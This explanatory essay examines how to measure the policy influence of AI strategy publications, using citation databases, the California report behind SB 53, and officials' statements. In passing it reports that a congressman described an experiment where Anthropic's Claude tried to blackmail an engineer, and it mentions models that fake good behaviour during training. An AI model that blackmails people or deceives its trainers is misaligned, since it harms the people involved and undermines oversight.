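# Measuring the influence of an AI strategy publication after the fact

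## What influence means and what has to be measured

An AI strategy publication is a public text that makes a case about how artificial intelligence will develop and what governments, companies or funders should do about it. It can be a book, essay, scenario, open letter or policy proposal. Technical papers on how to train a model and private memos to ministers do not count. Authors usually write strategy publications to change what powerful actors do, and foundations pay for some of them for the same reason, so both have reason to check afterwards whether anything changed.

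Five examples show how much the form varies:

- In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the fate of humanity would come to depend on machines more intelligent than humans. According to the Oxford Martin School (2014), which announced the book, he also asked whether humans could use their first move to make such machines survivable.
- With the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months.
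- METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is a proposal from a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Each developer would state in advance which capabilities it could not handle safely with its current safeguards, and would stop scaling up if its models reached them.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the coming of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across complex knowledge work) and on the race for it between the United States and China.
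- Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story of a fictional American company that builds superhuman AI, and gave it two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

### Reach, uptake, influence and accuracy

It is easy to run together who saw a text, who used it, what it changed and whether its predictions came true.

Reach is how many people saw the text and who they were. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of one interview in the first weeks. Team members also gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. If the aim is to change how AI companies behave, the talk at OpenAI could count for more than most of the page views. The pause letter's page shows 31,810 signatures, which is some evidence of reach but little evidence of changed minds, since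 a signatory may have held the same view before reading the letter.

Uptake is a decision-maker's visible use of the text's ideas, wording or proposals, such as a quotation in a minister's speech or a clause in a company's policy. Wide reach does not guarantee faithful uptake. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it and that Bostrom saw his ideas gaining traction at large technology companies, but complained that those ideas were often mischaracterized. An executive who acts on a garbled version of a book has still been influenced by it, but is not doing what its author argued for.

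Influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had published the text. Uptake does not establish influence, because a senator may quote an essay in support of a bill she would have introduced anyway. Influence can also occur without visible uptake. *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (William T. Grant Foundation, 2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing that research evidence supports it. Similarly, an engineer could run a safety test for years without learning whose proposal led to the rule that requires it.

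Some scholars use a narrower notion of influence. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) quotes a definition of "policy impact" as something that references in policy documents can reflect. Such a reference is a trace, an observable sign of possible influence. It shows that somebody cited the work, but not what the policy would have looked like without it.

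The words "published the text" raise a further complication, because people who write strategy papers also brief officials, advise companies and give interviews. METR opened its proposal by mentioning that it had been consulting with several parties on the idea, and a footnote points to discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator, a British cabinet minister and Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. Some of the uptake apparently came before publication, so it cannot be an effect of it. An evaluator may reasonably measure the whole campaign instead of the one document, but needs to decide which before starting.

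Accuracy is also separate from influence. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation and that their goal was predictive accuracy. They named 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with median estimates somewhat later, and they have taken bets on the result. Diego Basch wagered $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit staked $800 against $100 that the scenario would be less accurate, as of April 2028, than a forecast Kokotajlo had written in August 2021. The results of these bets won't show whether a government or company acted on the scenario.

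The 2021 forecast also shows the gap between predicting a policy and causing it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that the forecast got many things wrong, but they credit it with predicting sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. They do not claim that it caused the controls.

A forecast can be influential even if it is wrong, and an accurate one can be ignored. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and within two months Trent Kannegieter disputed the assumptions behind the claim in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). Even if Kannegieter is right, officials may have changed their plans after reading Aschenbrenner's essays. Influence can also change whether a forecast comes true. Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. If officials started one because they had read him, the prediction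 would come true through its own influence. A disaster scenario may likewise turn out wrong because it frightened its readers into caution.

### How decision-makers use a text

The usual way to classify uptake goes back to a 1979 paper by the sociologist Carol Weiss on how officials use social science. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) summarizes her typology and later additions to it.

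Instrumental use means applying research directly to a decision. METR's proposal suits this use because it lists what a good policy should contain: limits on capabilities, protections, evaluations, a planned response and a way to hold the developer accountable. A company that drafts its own policy from that list is using the proposal instrumentally. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023.

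Conceptual use means that a text changes how someone thinks about a problem, without being tied to a particular decision. *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a blog post Sam Altman wrote before he co-founded OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. This looks like conceptual use, but praise is weak evidence that the book changed his mind, since he may have liked it because he already agreed with it.

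Weiss suspected that conceptual use was the most common kind. Kappan, an education magazine, quotes her 1977 observation that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". But she also thought that ideas that reach government indirectly are often oversimplified or wrong, and wrote that the process could resemble "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment. Brundage's complaint about the reception of Bostrom's book is an example.

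Symbolic use means citing a text to justify a position already taken, as politicians do when they settle on a bill and then look for a report to cite. (The William T. Grant Foundation treats "tactical", "political" and "symbolic" use as one category, while the National Research Council lists symbolic use separately.) The pause letter has a likely example. It quotes OpenAI's statement that independent review and limits on the growth of computing power might become important "at some point", and replies that the point is now. The idea of a pause is unlikely to have come from OpenAI, but the quotation made the demand more awkward for OpenAI to reject. A footnote to the same letter lists Bostrom's book among twelve works supporting the claim that AI poses profound risks, which may be symbolic use too.

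Symbolic use should count as some influence because, as the National Research Council points out, opponents find it harder to ignore a policymaker who argues from evidence. A report that didn't change a minister's mind may still have supplied the argument that got the minister's bill through committee. Conceptual use can be deep and sincere yet affect no outcome if the person whose mind changed had no say in the decision.

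The categories are also hard to apply. Their boundaries blur, researchers cannot observe officials' thinking, and the National Research Council doubts that officials themselves can sharply distinguish the categories. Even a perfect classification would describe how people used a text without measuring its effect.

### The quantity to estimate

To put a size on influence, an evaluator lists the outcomes that the text could have affected and compares their probabilities with and without it. The value of publishing is

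Σ [P(outcome | published) − P(outcome | not published)] × value of the outcome

where P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given that" and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. The outcomes on the list have to exclude one another and cover every possibility. The differences in the square brackets then add up to zero, because whatever probability one outcome gains, the others lose. This has a convenient consequence: only the gaps in value between outcomes matter, and adding the same amount to every value leaves the total unchanged.

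Here is an example, in which all the numbers are invented. A think tank publishes a report that proposes a law obliging AI developers to disclose their safety tests. With the report, parliament has a 30% chance of passing the law within five years. Without it, the chance is 25%. The law is worth 100 units and no law is worth 0. The report is then worth

(0.30 − 0.25) × 100 + (0.70 − 0.75) × 0 = 5 units.

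Suppose that parliament did pass the law, and assume that the report could only help the law and never hurt it. Then of every 30 cases in which the law passes with the report, it would have passed without the report in 25. The report made the difference in the other 5, or one in six, so its expected value once the law has passed is about 17 units. Had parliament rejected the law, the value would be 0. Weighting 17 by 30% and 0 by 70% gives back the original 5. Replacing the 30% with 100% and leaving the 25% alone would credit the report with 75 units, which is too many, because the other things that helped the law through, perhaps a scandal or an election, would mostly have happened without the report as well. Even when the outcome is known, the evaluator still has to estimate the 25%, which nobody can observe.

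Often a text affects only the timing. Acceleration is influence that brings an outcome forward although it would have come anyway, and the formula for it is simpler:

months gained × value per month.

If parliament would have passed the disclosure law anyway, but the report brought it forward by four months, and each month with the law in force is worth 2 units, then the report is worth 8 units. With these (again invented) numbers, speeding up a law that was certain to pass is worth more than adding five percentage points to the chance of an uncertain one. The value per month can also vary. Four months of disclosure just before a company releases a dangerous model could be worth far more than four months in a quiet year.

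### Why the sign matters

Both formulas can give a negative number. Suppose the same imaginary report also persuades some officials that AI will decide which country dominates the century. This raises the chance of a rushed government AI programme, which the evaluator values at −200 units, from 10% to 13%, and so adds 0.03 × (−200) = −6 units. If the values can be added together, the report's total falls from 5 to −1. The report has then made things slightly worse by its authors' own standards, even though it made the law more likely.

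Warnings about AI carry this risk because an argument that a technology is dangerous is usually also an argument that it is powerful, and some readers will conclude that they had better build it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he floated a "Manhattan Project for AI". The two men co-founded OpenAI later that year. If Bostrom's book helped to bring this about, two people could agree on every probability in the formula and still disagree about whether the book's influence was positive or negative, because one thinks that OpenAI set off a race and the other thinks that Google alone at the frontier would have been worse.

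METR saw the same danger in its own proposal. It wrote that responsible scaling policies could "even increase" risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could, and it suggested an escape clause for that situation. In October 2023, a month after publication, METR revised the page because some readers worried that it would seem to present voluntary policies as a good substitute for regulation. If legislators had read it that way, the proposal would have made a law less likely, but every company that adopted a policy would still have counted as a success in a tally of uptake.

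### One cause among several

The founding of OpenAI also shows the difference between contribution and counterfactual attribution. A text contributed to an outcome if it was one of several causes, whether or not it was decisive. Counterfactual attribution is an estimate of how much less likely, later or different the outcome would have been without the text. Altman and Musk had both praised *Superintelligence*, so it is plausible that the book contributed. But according to Fortune (2026), Musk testified in court in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life-forms, at a meeting in 2015. This is the recollection of a party to a lawsuit, eleven years on, and it does not rule out the book, which may be part of the reason Page's attitude alarmed him. Counterfactual attribution would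 require an estimate of how likely OpenAI would have been with the quarrel but without the book. That depends on the book's replaceability, the chance that another text or person would have had the same effect. If another author would have alarmed Altman and Musk a few months later, and they would then have founded the same company, the book still contributed to the founding but only brought it forward by a few months.

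## Citations in government documents and laws

The easiest way to look for a publication's influence on government is to search official documents for its title. Several companies sell databases that do this across millions of documents. These databases work tolerably well for research in economics or health, but they miss much of the influence an AI strategy publication might have had, partly because of how they match references and partly because of how legislators write laws.

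### How a policy-citation database works

Overton launched in 2019 and is, according to its makers, the largest index of policy documents in the world. Szomszor and Adie (2022) explain how it works in *Overton*. The company collects publications from a list of organisations, which in December 2021 had more than 30,000 entries, including ministries, parliaments, courts, central banks, intergovernmental bodies such as the World Bank, think tanks and charities. A crawler visits their websites and downloads public documents, mostly PDFs. Software then extracts each document's title, authors and date, and picks out text that looks like references.

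The software then splits each string into parts, such as journal, title and year, and searches for the same combination in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works. A match yields a DOI (digital object identifier), the permanent code that publishers register for journal articles and many books. The software also compares the strings with documents already in Overton to find references from one policy document to another. Overton prioritizes precision over recall, so it misses some real references in order to record fewer false ones.

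Overton defines policy documents as "documents written primarily for or by policymakers" that come from a policy-focused source. Because this includes documents written for policymakers, a think tank's briefing counts just as a ministry's white paper does, even if no official ever opened the briefing.

Most of these documents contain no citations that the software can detect. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a scholarly reference in 7.7% of 17.5 million documents from June 2025, and a reference to another policy document in 10.6%. Governments published 85.7% of the documents, but only 4.7% of government documents cited any scholarship, compared with 31.0% of think tank documents. These shares imply that think tanks publish 6% of the documents but about a quarter of those that cite scholarship. A total of policy citations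 that isn't broken down by source may therefore include many from think tanks.

In an earlier snapshot of 4.9 million PDFs, Szomszor and Adie found that 4.4% of the files held 89% of all scholarly references. One document in the 2025 data has 14,633 references. A citation in a list that long is much weaker evidence that anyone used the work than one of three footnotes in a white paper.

In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) examined 18.3 million papers published between 2010 and 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them by June 2020. The share was 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities but 0.93% in mathematics and computer science, so a low count may be normal for a computer science paper. The share also fell from 6.47% for papers from 2010 to 0.78% for papers from 2019, because citations take years to build up. Szomszor and Adie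 put the average age of a cited work at around ten years. Bornmann and colleagues, using a different snapshot, got 6.7 years for all policy documents and 5.8 for those on climate change. By either estimate, somebody who looks up a 2025 paper in 2026 should expect to find few policy citations, even if officials later cite it heavily.

English-language documents make up 67.1% of the database but contain 83.3% of its scholarly references. The software matches Western reference styles best and probably misses many references in Chinese and Japanese documents. If it finds no Chinese citations of a publication about competition between the United States and China, that is no evidence that Chinese officials ignored the publication.

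### How well the counts match other records

Szomszor and Adie compared Overton's counts with two other records of influence. (Adie founded Overton, and the company that runs it paid for the study.)

The first record came from British research councils, which require academics to report the effects of their grants, including effects on policy. Across 67,702 projects, the correlation between the number of policy effects academics reported and the number of citations in Overton was 0.42, so the citation counts account for about 18% of the variation in the reports. The correlation fell to 0.32 when the comparison covered only reported citations, which should have matched Overton's counts most closely.

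The correlations vary erratically by funder. The correlation for reported citations was 0.70 at the Economic and Social Research Council but 0.20 at the Medical Research Council, although Overton covers medicine well. For policy effects of all kinds, the correlation in drama and theatre studies was 0.76. Only 7% of projects had reported any policy effect, so a few projects with large numbers could account for some of these correlations. Large projects also produce more papers and have more effects to report, which would raise both counts even if citations were a poor guide to influence.

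The other record was the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels graded British universities partly on short case studies of impact. These often rely on testimony from people who used the research. Szomszor and Adie tested whether universities with more top-graded case studies in a subject also had more research among the most cited in policy documents, using three cut-offs for "most cited". At the best-fitting cut-off, the correlation was 0.52 in economics and 0.47 in social work and social policy. In politics and international studies, probably the nearest subject to AI strategy, the three correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 and none was statistically significant. The highest correlation in computer science was 0.30.

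This was a hard test for Overton, because the panels also rewarded impact unrelated to policy, and the published grades do not separate the two. Even a perfect correlation would show only that Overton finds the influence academics and assessors already believe in, and they may be wrong about what would have happened without the research.

### What a citation says about use

A citation is evidence that a publication was used, but it doesn't show how. Overton records instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use in the same way.

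Overton also records hostile citations. Bornmann and colleagues ranked its organisations by how many climate papers they cite. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank listed in a database of organisations alleged to spread climate disinformation, came ninth with 12,914 papers, ahead of the Government of Canada. Climate scientists would presumably not count all of the institute's citations as policy successes.

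Citations become rarer as documents get closer to a decision, which makes evaluation harder. A scientific assessment may have thousands of references, but the policy brief that summarises it often deliberately omits them, and the final law usually has none. Bornmann and colleagues therefore suggest following the documents from assessment to brief to government report to statute, and comparing the wording of the later ones, where the citations have disappeared.

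Overton's labels also need checking. It listed the UK's Committee on Climate Change as a think tank, although the government set up the committee to support its climate policy. An evaluator who filtered out think tanks to focus on official bodies would have missed one of the most relevant ones.

### Why AI strategy texts slip through

*Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies all appeared as web pages without a DOI. A ministry could cite any of them in a footnote, and Overton would fail to match the reference through Crossref. It can also miss preprints, because arXiv registers its DOIs with a different agency. A report from a large think tank is more likely to be matched, since Overton may hold it as a policy document and link references to it that way. Overton is therefore more likely to count citations of institutional reports than of self-published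 web pages, regardless of their actual influence.

Much of the communication between AI strategists and governments is private. Advisers circulate drafts, brief officials in person and comment on unpublished bills. An official who took an idea from a briefing has no public document to cite, and if she later cites the published version, the influence will appear to have happened later than it did.

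Citation counts can also overstate influence, because think tanks cite one another. The field is small, and many of its authors know each other, review each other's drafts and share funders. Ten citations from ten AI policy institutes may reflect one conversation among people who already agreed. Murat and colleagues found that 38.0% of think tank documents cite another policy document, against 7.4% of government documents, so citations from think tanks can easily outweigh those from governments.

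### Methods that need no citation

Legislators copy from one another, often without saying so. Very few bills in the US Congress become law, but those that do often contain language from bills that failed. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015), John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp traced this "text reuse" with local alignment, a technique biologists developed for comparing genetic sequences. A program lines up two texts, adds points for matching words, subtracts points for gaps and mismatches, and returns the highest-scoring passages. It can find a shared passage even if somebody has inserted a clause or swapped a few words. The researchers used it to look for the origins of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, in earlier bills.

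An evaluator could compare a strategy publication with every version of a bill in the same way. They would first have to remove passages that also occur in unrelated bills, because legal boilerplate would produce worthless matches. They would also need dates, because a match alone does not show who copied whom or whether both texts copied a third. A drafter could paste METR's list of what a scaling policy should contain into a bill with few changes, but would not do the same with a scene from *AI 2027*. If measuring text reuse suggests that proposals have more influence than scenarios, that may only be because proposals are easier to copy.

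Ideas can spread without shared wording, so an evaluator can compare themes instead. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) did this for American states. They searched for AI committees set up by legislatures or governors, found them in 31 states, and collected the 18 reports the committees had published. They noted every risk each report mentioned and assigned it to one or more of 24 categories from the AI Risk Repository, a taxonomy that draws on 65 documents, mostly from the research literature. They could then compare how often each risk came up in the reports and in those documents.

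Some risks were about equally common in both. Misinformation appeared in 46% of the literature and 44% of the committee reports. Unequal performance across social groups was more common in the reports (50% against 17%). The largest gap concerned AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. This risk appeared in 48% of the literature and in none of the 18 reports. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the literature and about one report in six. (The paper's text gives 13% and its table 16%; three reports out of 18 would be just under 17%.)

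None of the state reports in the sample mentions a conflict between AI's goals and ours, the central worry of *Superintelligence* and *AI 2027*. If these works had strongly influenced the state committees, at least one report should have mentioned it. This absence is better evidence than a match would be, because a committee can arrive at a common worry such as bias without reading any particular work. But the comparison has weaknesses. One researcher did most of the matching, and the literature consists of works that set out to classify risks, while several committees mainly wanted to know how AI could help their state's economy. The result also depends on which documents were chosen. California's entry is a 2023 report on generative AI. The state's 2025 report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, discusses both loss of control and models that pretend to behave well during training,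 so including it would have raised the count from zero to one.

### The California report and SB 53

The 2025 report is also the best case for trying these methods on an AI law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on the safety of frontier models. The same month he asked three experts to lead a report on how California should govern the technology. It was published in draft in March 2025 and in final form on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sets out eight principles and states that it does not argue for or against any particular legislation. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers.

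Much of what the report recommends recurs in the law. The overlap looks less impressive next to the bill that Newsom had vetoed before the report existed:

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California report (2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety practices | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Recommended | Included |
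| Reporting of incidents | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Assessment by third parties | Annual audits required | Recommended | No audit required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not among the principles | Not required |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Included | Not among the principles | Included |

Every measure that the report and SB 53 share was already in SB 1047 in some form. SB 53 also kept the computing cluster from SB 1047, though none of the report's eight principles mentions it. The legislature asked for less auditing than the report's support for third-party evaluation might have suggested.

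The law's text acknowledges the report, though statutes usually cite nothing. Its opening findings credit the working group behind the report with recommending sound principles for AI policy. Other findings follow the report's wording closely, including the principle that targeted interventions "should balance the technology's benefits and material risks". A text-reuse program would easily detect the shared wording, while a reference matcher might miss the connection because the findings name the group and not the report's title. The copying shows that whoever drafted the findings worked from the report. But findings only explain why a legislature is acting, and the duties in the rest of the law may have come from somewhere else.

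The order of events helps show which parts of SB 53 the working group's report may have influenced. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, and by the end of February it contained the whistleblower protections and the computing cluster. The working group released its draft on 18 March, so its publication cannot explain either provision. The duties to publish safety practices and report incidents entered the bill in July, about three weeks after the final report, and Wiener said they were based on the group's recommendations. This sequence is consistent with influence, but Wiener had proposed versions of both duties a year earlier in SB 1047, and he had welcomed the March draft as building on conversations that the legislature began in 2024. SB 1047 probably influenced the report too, since the report describes it as partly an attempt to make safety practices transparent.

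The report may have affected the bill's chances much more than its content. Newsom had vetoed one bill and commissioned the report, so he could sign a second bill that followed it without seeming to reverse himself. This would be symbolic use, but it could still have decided whether California got a law. The documents are not enough to establish the report's effect. Bommasani and colleagues mention that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills on published safety protocols and annual audits at the time, so California might have passed something similar anyway. Wiener had also learned from the veto what Newsom would not accept, which alone could explain why the second bill was narrower.

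For most strategy publications, the search has to go at least one step past the documents a law names. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues bases its account of AI's capabilities and risks directly on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts. SB 53's findings name the California group but not the international report. A search of the statute alone would therefore miss Bengio's report, but following the citations back would find it in two steps. The same is true of any essay or think tank paper in the California report's bibliography, although each step back leaves more room for other influences on the law.

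### A search protocol for one publication

The following steps need a subscription to Overton or a similar database, a search engine and perhaps a week of work.

1. Write down what to search for before looking at any results: the title, the authors' names, the web address, the DOI if there is one, and two or three phrases or proposals that are distinctive of the text. "Superintelligence" on its own is useless as a search term for Bostrom's book, because other people use the word.

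2. Establish when each phrase and proposal first appeared anywhere, including in drafts, talks and earlier bills. Uses from before publication go in a separate column. For METR's proposal that column would not be empty, because politicians were already discussing responsible scaling.

3. Search Overton for the DOI and also for the title and phrases in full text. Sort the results by hand into governments, intergovernmental bodies and think tanks, without relying on the database's labels. Remove documents by the authors themselves, their employers and their funders.

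4. Search the websites of the relevant parliaments, ministries and agencies directly. Then check how many of the citations found this way Overton also has. If a hand search turns up ten official documents that cite the text and Overton has recorded only four of those citations, its total is probably far too low.

5. Read the passage around every citation. Note whether the document agrees with the text, rejects it or merely lists it, and whether the citation supports a recommendation or sits in the background section.

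6. For each official report that cites the text, look for later reports and bills that draw on that report, and record how many steps lie between the publication and the decision.

7. Compare the text's proposals with each version of any resulting bill, and with earlier bills by the same legislators. Make a table like the one for SB 53, and mark every provision that predates the publication.

8. Run steps 3 to 5 for two or three comparable publications from the same year. Twelve government citations mean little if every paper on the subject got about a dozen.

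9. Keep the searches that found nothing, together with their dates, and repeat the whole search after one, three and five years. Where the law allows, request the drafts and briefing notes behind the most important decision, since these are the documents that no database holds.

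## Statements by officials and the legislative record

Lawmakers sometimes say where the ideas in a law came from, though the text of the law rarely does. Officials give interviews and speeches, question witnesses at hearings and send them written questions afterwards, and legislatures keep much of this word for word. An evaluator who searches these records for a publication's title can find uptake that citation databases would miss. It is harder to judge how strong each statement is as evidence, since politicians speak in public with an audience in mind.

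### Ranking the statements

Some statements would be easy to explain even if the text had changed nothing, and others would be hard to explain. From weakest to strongest:

1. The official claims to have read the text. This is evidence of reach and little else, because the claim costs nothing and nobody checks it. Owning a copy is weaker still. At a congressional hearing in June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, recalled seeing Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during a speech in 2018. Beall called it a very clear sign that China's leaders took AI seriously. It may only be a sign that somebody thought the book would look good on camera.

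2. The official repeats a claim that is distinctive of the text. The transcript of the same hearing, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), has an example. Representative Dunn described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and said he had it from a newsletter by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Even if Dunn hadn't named the newsletter, the details would have led back to Anthropic's research. A remark that AI is dangerous could have come from anywhere.

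3. The official cites the text as a reason for a position. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it while calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She tied the essay to a demand, which is more than saying she had read it. But she may have wanted a pause already, in which case this was symbolic use.

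4. The official acts against an earlier position. A senator who has spoken against a pause and then votes for one risks looking inconsistent and annoying allies, so something has probably changed. Governor Newsom's signature on SB 53, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, comes close to this, although the second bill was narrower.

A reversal alone does not identify its cause, which could be a scandal, a donor or a new boss. The best evidence is a reversal by someone who also names the text as the reason, especially if naming it is awkward. (How much better can be put as a likelihood ratio, a comparison of how probable the statement is with and without influence.)

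### Vice President Vance and *AI 2027*

The best-known statement by an official about an AI strategy publication came from JD Vance, the American vice president. In May 2025, the month after *AI 2027* appeared, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he worried about AI and had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, though he had not listened to the episode. Vance didn't give a title, but the guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

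People who discussed the exchange online disagreed about whether it was good news for the scenario. Some considered it a very large success for a single piece of writing. They argued that American officials have for a decade treated competition with China as the starting point for every emerging technology, and mostly think of AI as they think of drones. A vice president who did not dismiss a pause and sensibly asked whether China would join one seemed to them to have understood the danger of losing control.

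Others thought the text had failed. They believed that a policymaker who has to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China, so a scenario that presents the choice this way works against regulation. Some of those who were impressed also warned against making too much of the interview, because engaging with a text falls far short of changing the government's priorities.

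The way the subject came up weakens the case for a large success. Douthat had discussed the scenario with Kokotajlo in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), an episode of Interesting Times with Ross Douthat dated 15 May, only days before Vance's. Douthat also brought up the idea of a pause, which Vance declined to rule out but did not propose. However, Douthat may have asked about it because he had read *AI 2027*, in which case the text influenced the interview through him as well as through Vance.

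Vance's positions before and after the interview are better evidence than his answer. In February 2025, less than two months before the scenario came out, he gave a speech on AI at a summit in Paris. Soliman (2025), in *JD Vance Unveils America's AI Doctrine*, summarized its message as American leadership in AI and resistance to regulatory overreach. If the scenario had changed his views, he should have softened some of these positions later.

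In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance told journalists Americans should not be scared and compared the companies' requests for regulation to "a bit of a Trojan horse". Around the start of October he told NBC News that the mood reminded him of the panic over COVID-19. *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that he accepted that the risks were real but put the main responsibility on the developers, and feared that too much regulation could shield them from liability. He had earlier told companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop.

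In December 2026, JD Vance told students at Samford University in Alabama that superintelligence "will be just fine" as long as humans stay in control of the machines. According to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, he also asked Congress for legislation that would protect free speech from AI, which was unrelated to a pause.

Vance sometimes sounds uneasy about AI, but his concerns rarely resemble those in *AI 2027*. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* quotes him on a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and on people who ask AI for marital advice, which he found "kind of satanic". At Samford he cited the Book of Genesis on man's dominion over the earth. He also told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. A Catholic politician could hold all of these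 views without having read the scenario, and none of them repeats its distinctive claim that a company which automates its own AI research could lose control of the result within months. Vance may also have a political motive. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls his stance a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

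The government around Vance did become somewhat more cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order on AI security of 2 June 2026 and a national security memorandum four days later as a shift away from giving companies a relatively free hand. At the end of September, President Trump approved the use of independent auditors to assess AI systems, in an agreement that Vedomosti notes is not legally binding. An evaluator would need evidence connecting Vance's reading to one of these decisions, such as a memo he wrote or an aide's recollection, to credit the scenario with any of this. The timing alone is poor evidence, because more than a year had passed and the technology had changed a great deal.

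The interview shows that the scenario reached one of the most powerful readers in the world, and perhaps that it had some conceptual use. On policy, Vance's later record better fits the view that the text did not move him. The claim that it hardened him against a pause has less support, because he opposed heavy regulation before the scenario existed, and officials who reject a pause repeatedly raise competition with China on their own. When the same debate returned in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Vance might also have been even more dismissive without the scenario.

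### The House hearing of June 2025

About five weeks after the interview, on 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with China held its hearing on AI. The hearing was a natural place to bring up *AI 2027* if it was circulating in Congress. The witnesses were Clark, Beall and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist. None of them, nor any of the fourteen members who spoke, named the scenario or Kokotajlo. A search for "2027" alone would have misled an evaluator, because Clark used the year four times, twice about when he expected powerful AI and twice about how much electricity the industry would need.

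Several of the scenario's themes came up. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army and said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, asked whether a country losing control of its AI could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Beall distinguished a commercial race with China from a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time".

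The nearest match was a question from the Republican Nathaniel Moran. He understood that AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development, sometimes in ways humans couldn't control, and he asked what red line China must not cross. Beall replied that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors. Moran agreed, and repeated that America had to win the race. Automated AI research also drives the plot of *AI 2027*, but there the danger comes from an American company. If Moran took the idea from the scenario, he used a warning about the race to argue that America must win it.

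Moran could easily have got the theme elsewhere, though. Anthropic was studying automated AI research, and Moran said he was learning more as he listened to the witnesses. The theme is too common to count as the second grade of evidence. The same goes for Representative Torres's call to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, a comparison Altman had already used with Musk in 2015.

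Speakers at this hearing repeatedly named their sources, but none named *AI 2027*. Ro Khanna said he had studied the work of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and used it to argue for a tax code that favours hiring people over robots. Torres cited a Politico analysis of planned clean energy projects. Seth Moulton quoted his own newspaper article from two years before. Beall referred to a report by two think tanks which estimated that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in one year. The omission of *AI 2027* is modest evidence that it was not an important reference for these members. This evidence does not extend to the rest of Congress, and because the hearing was about China, members had reason to prefer sources on chips and energy.

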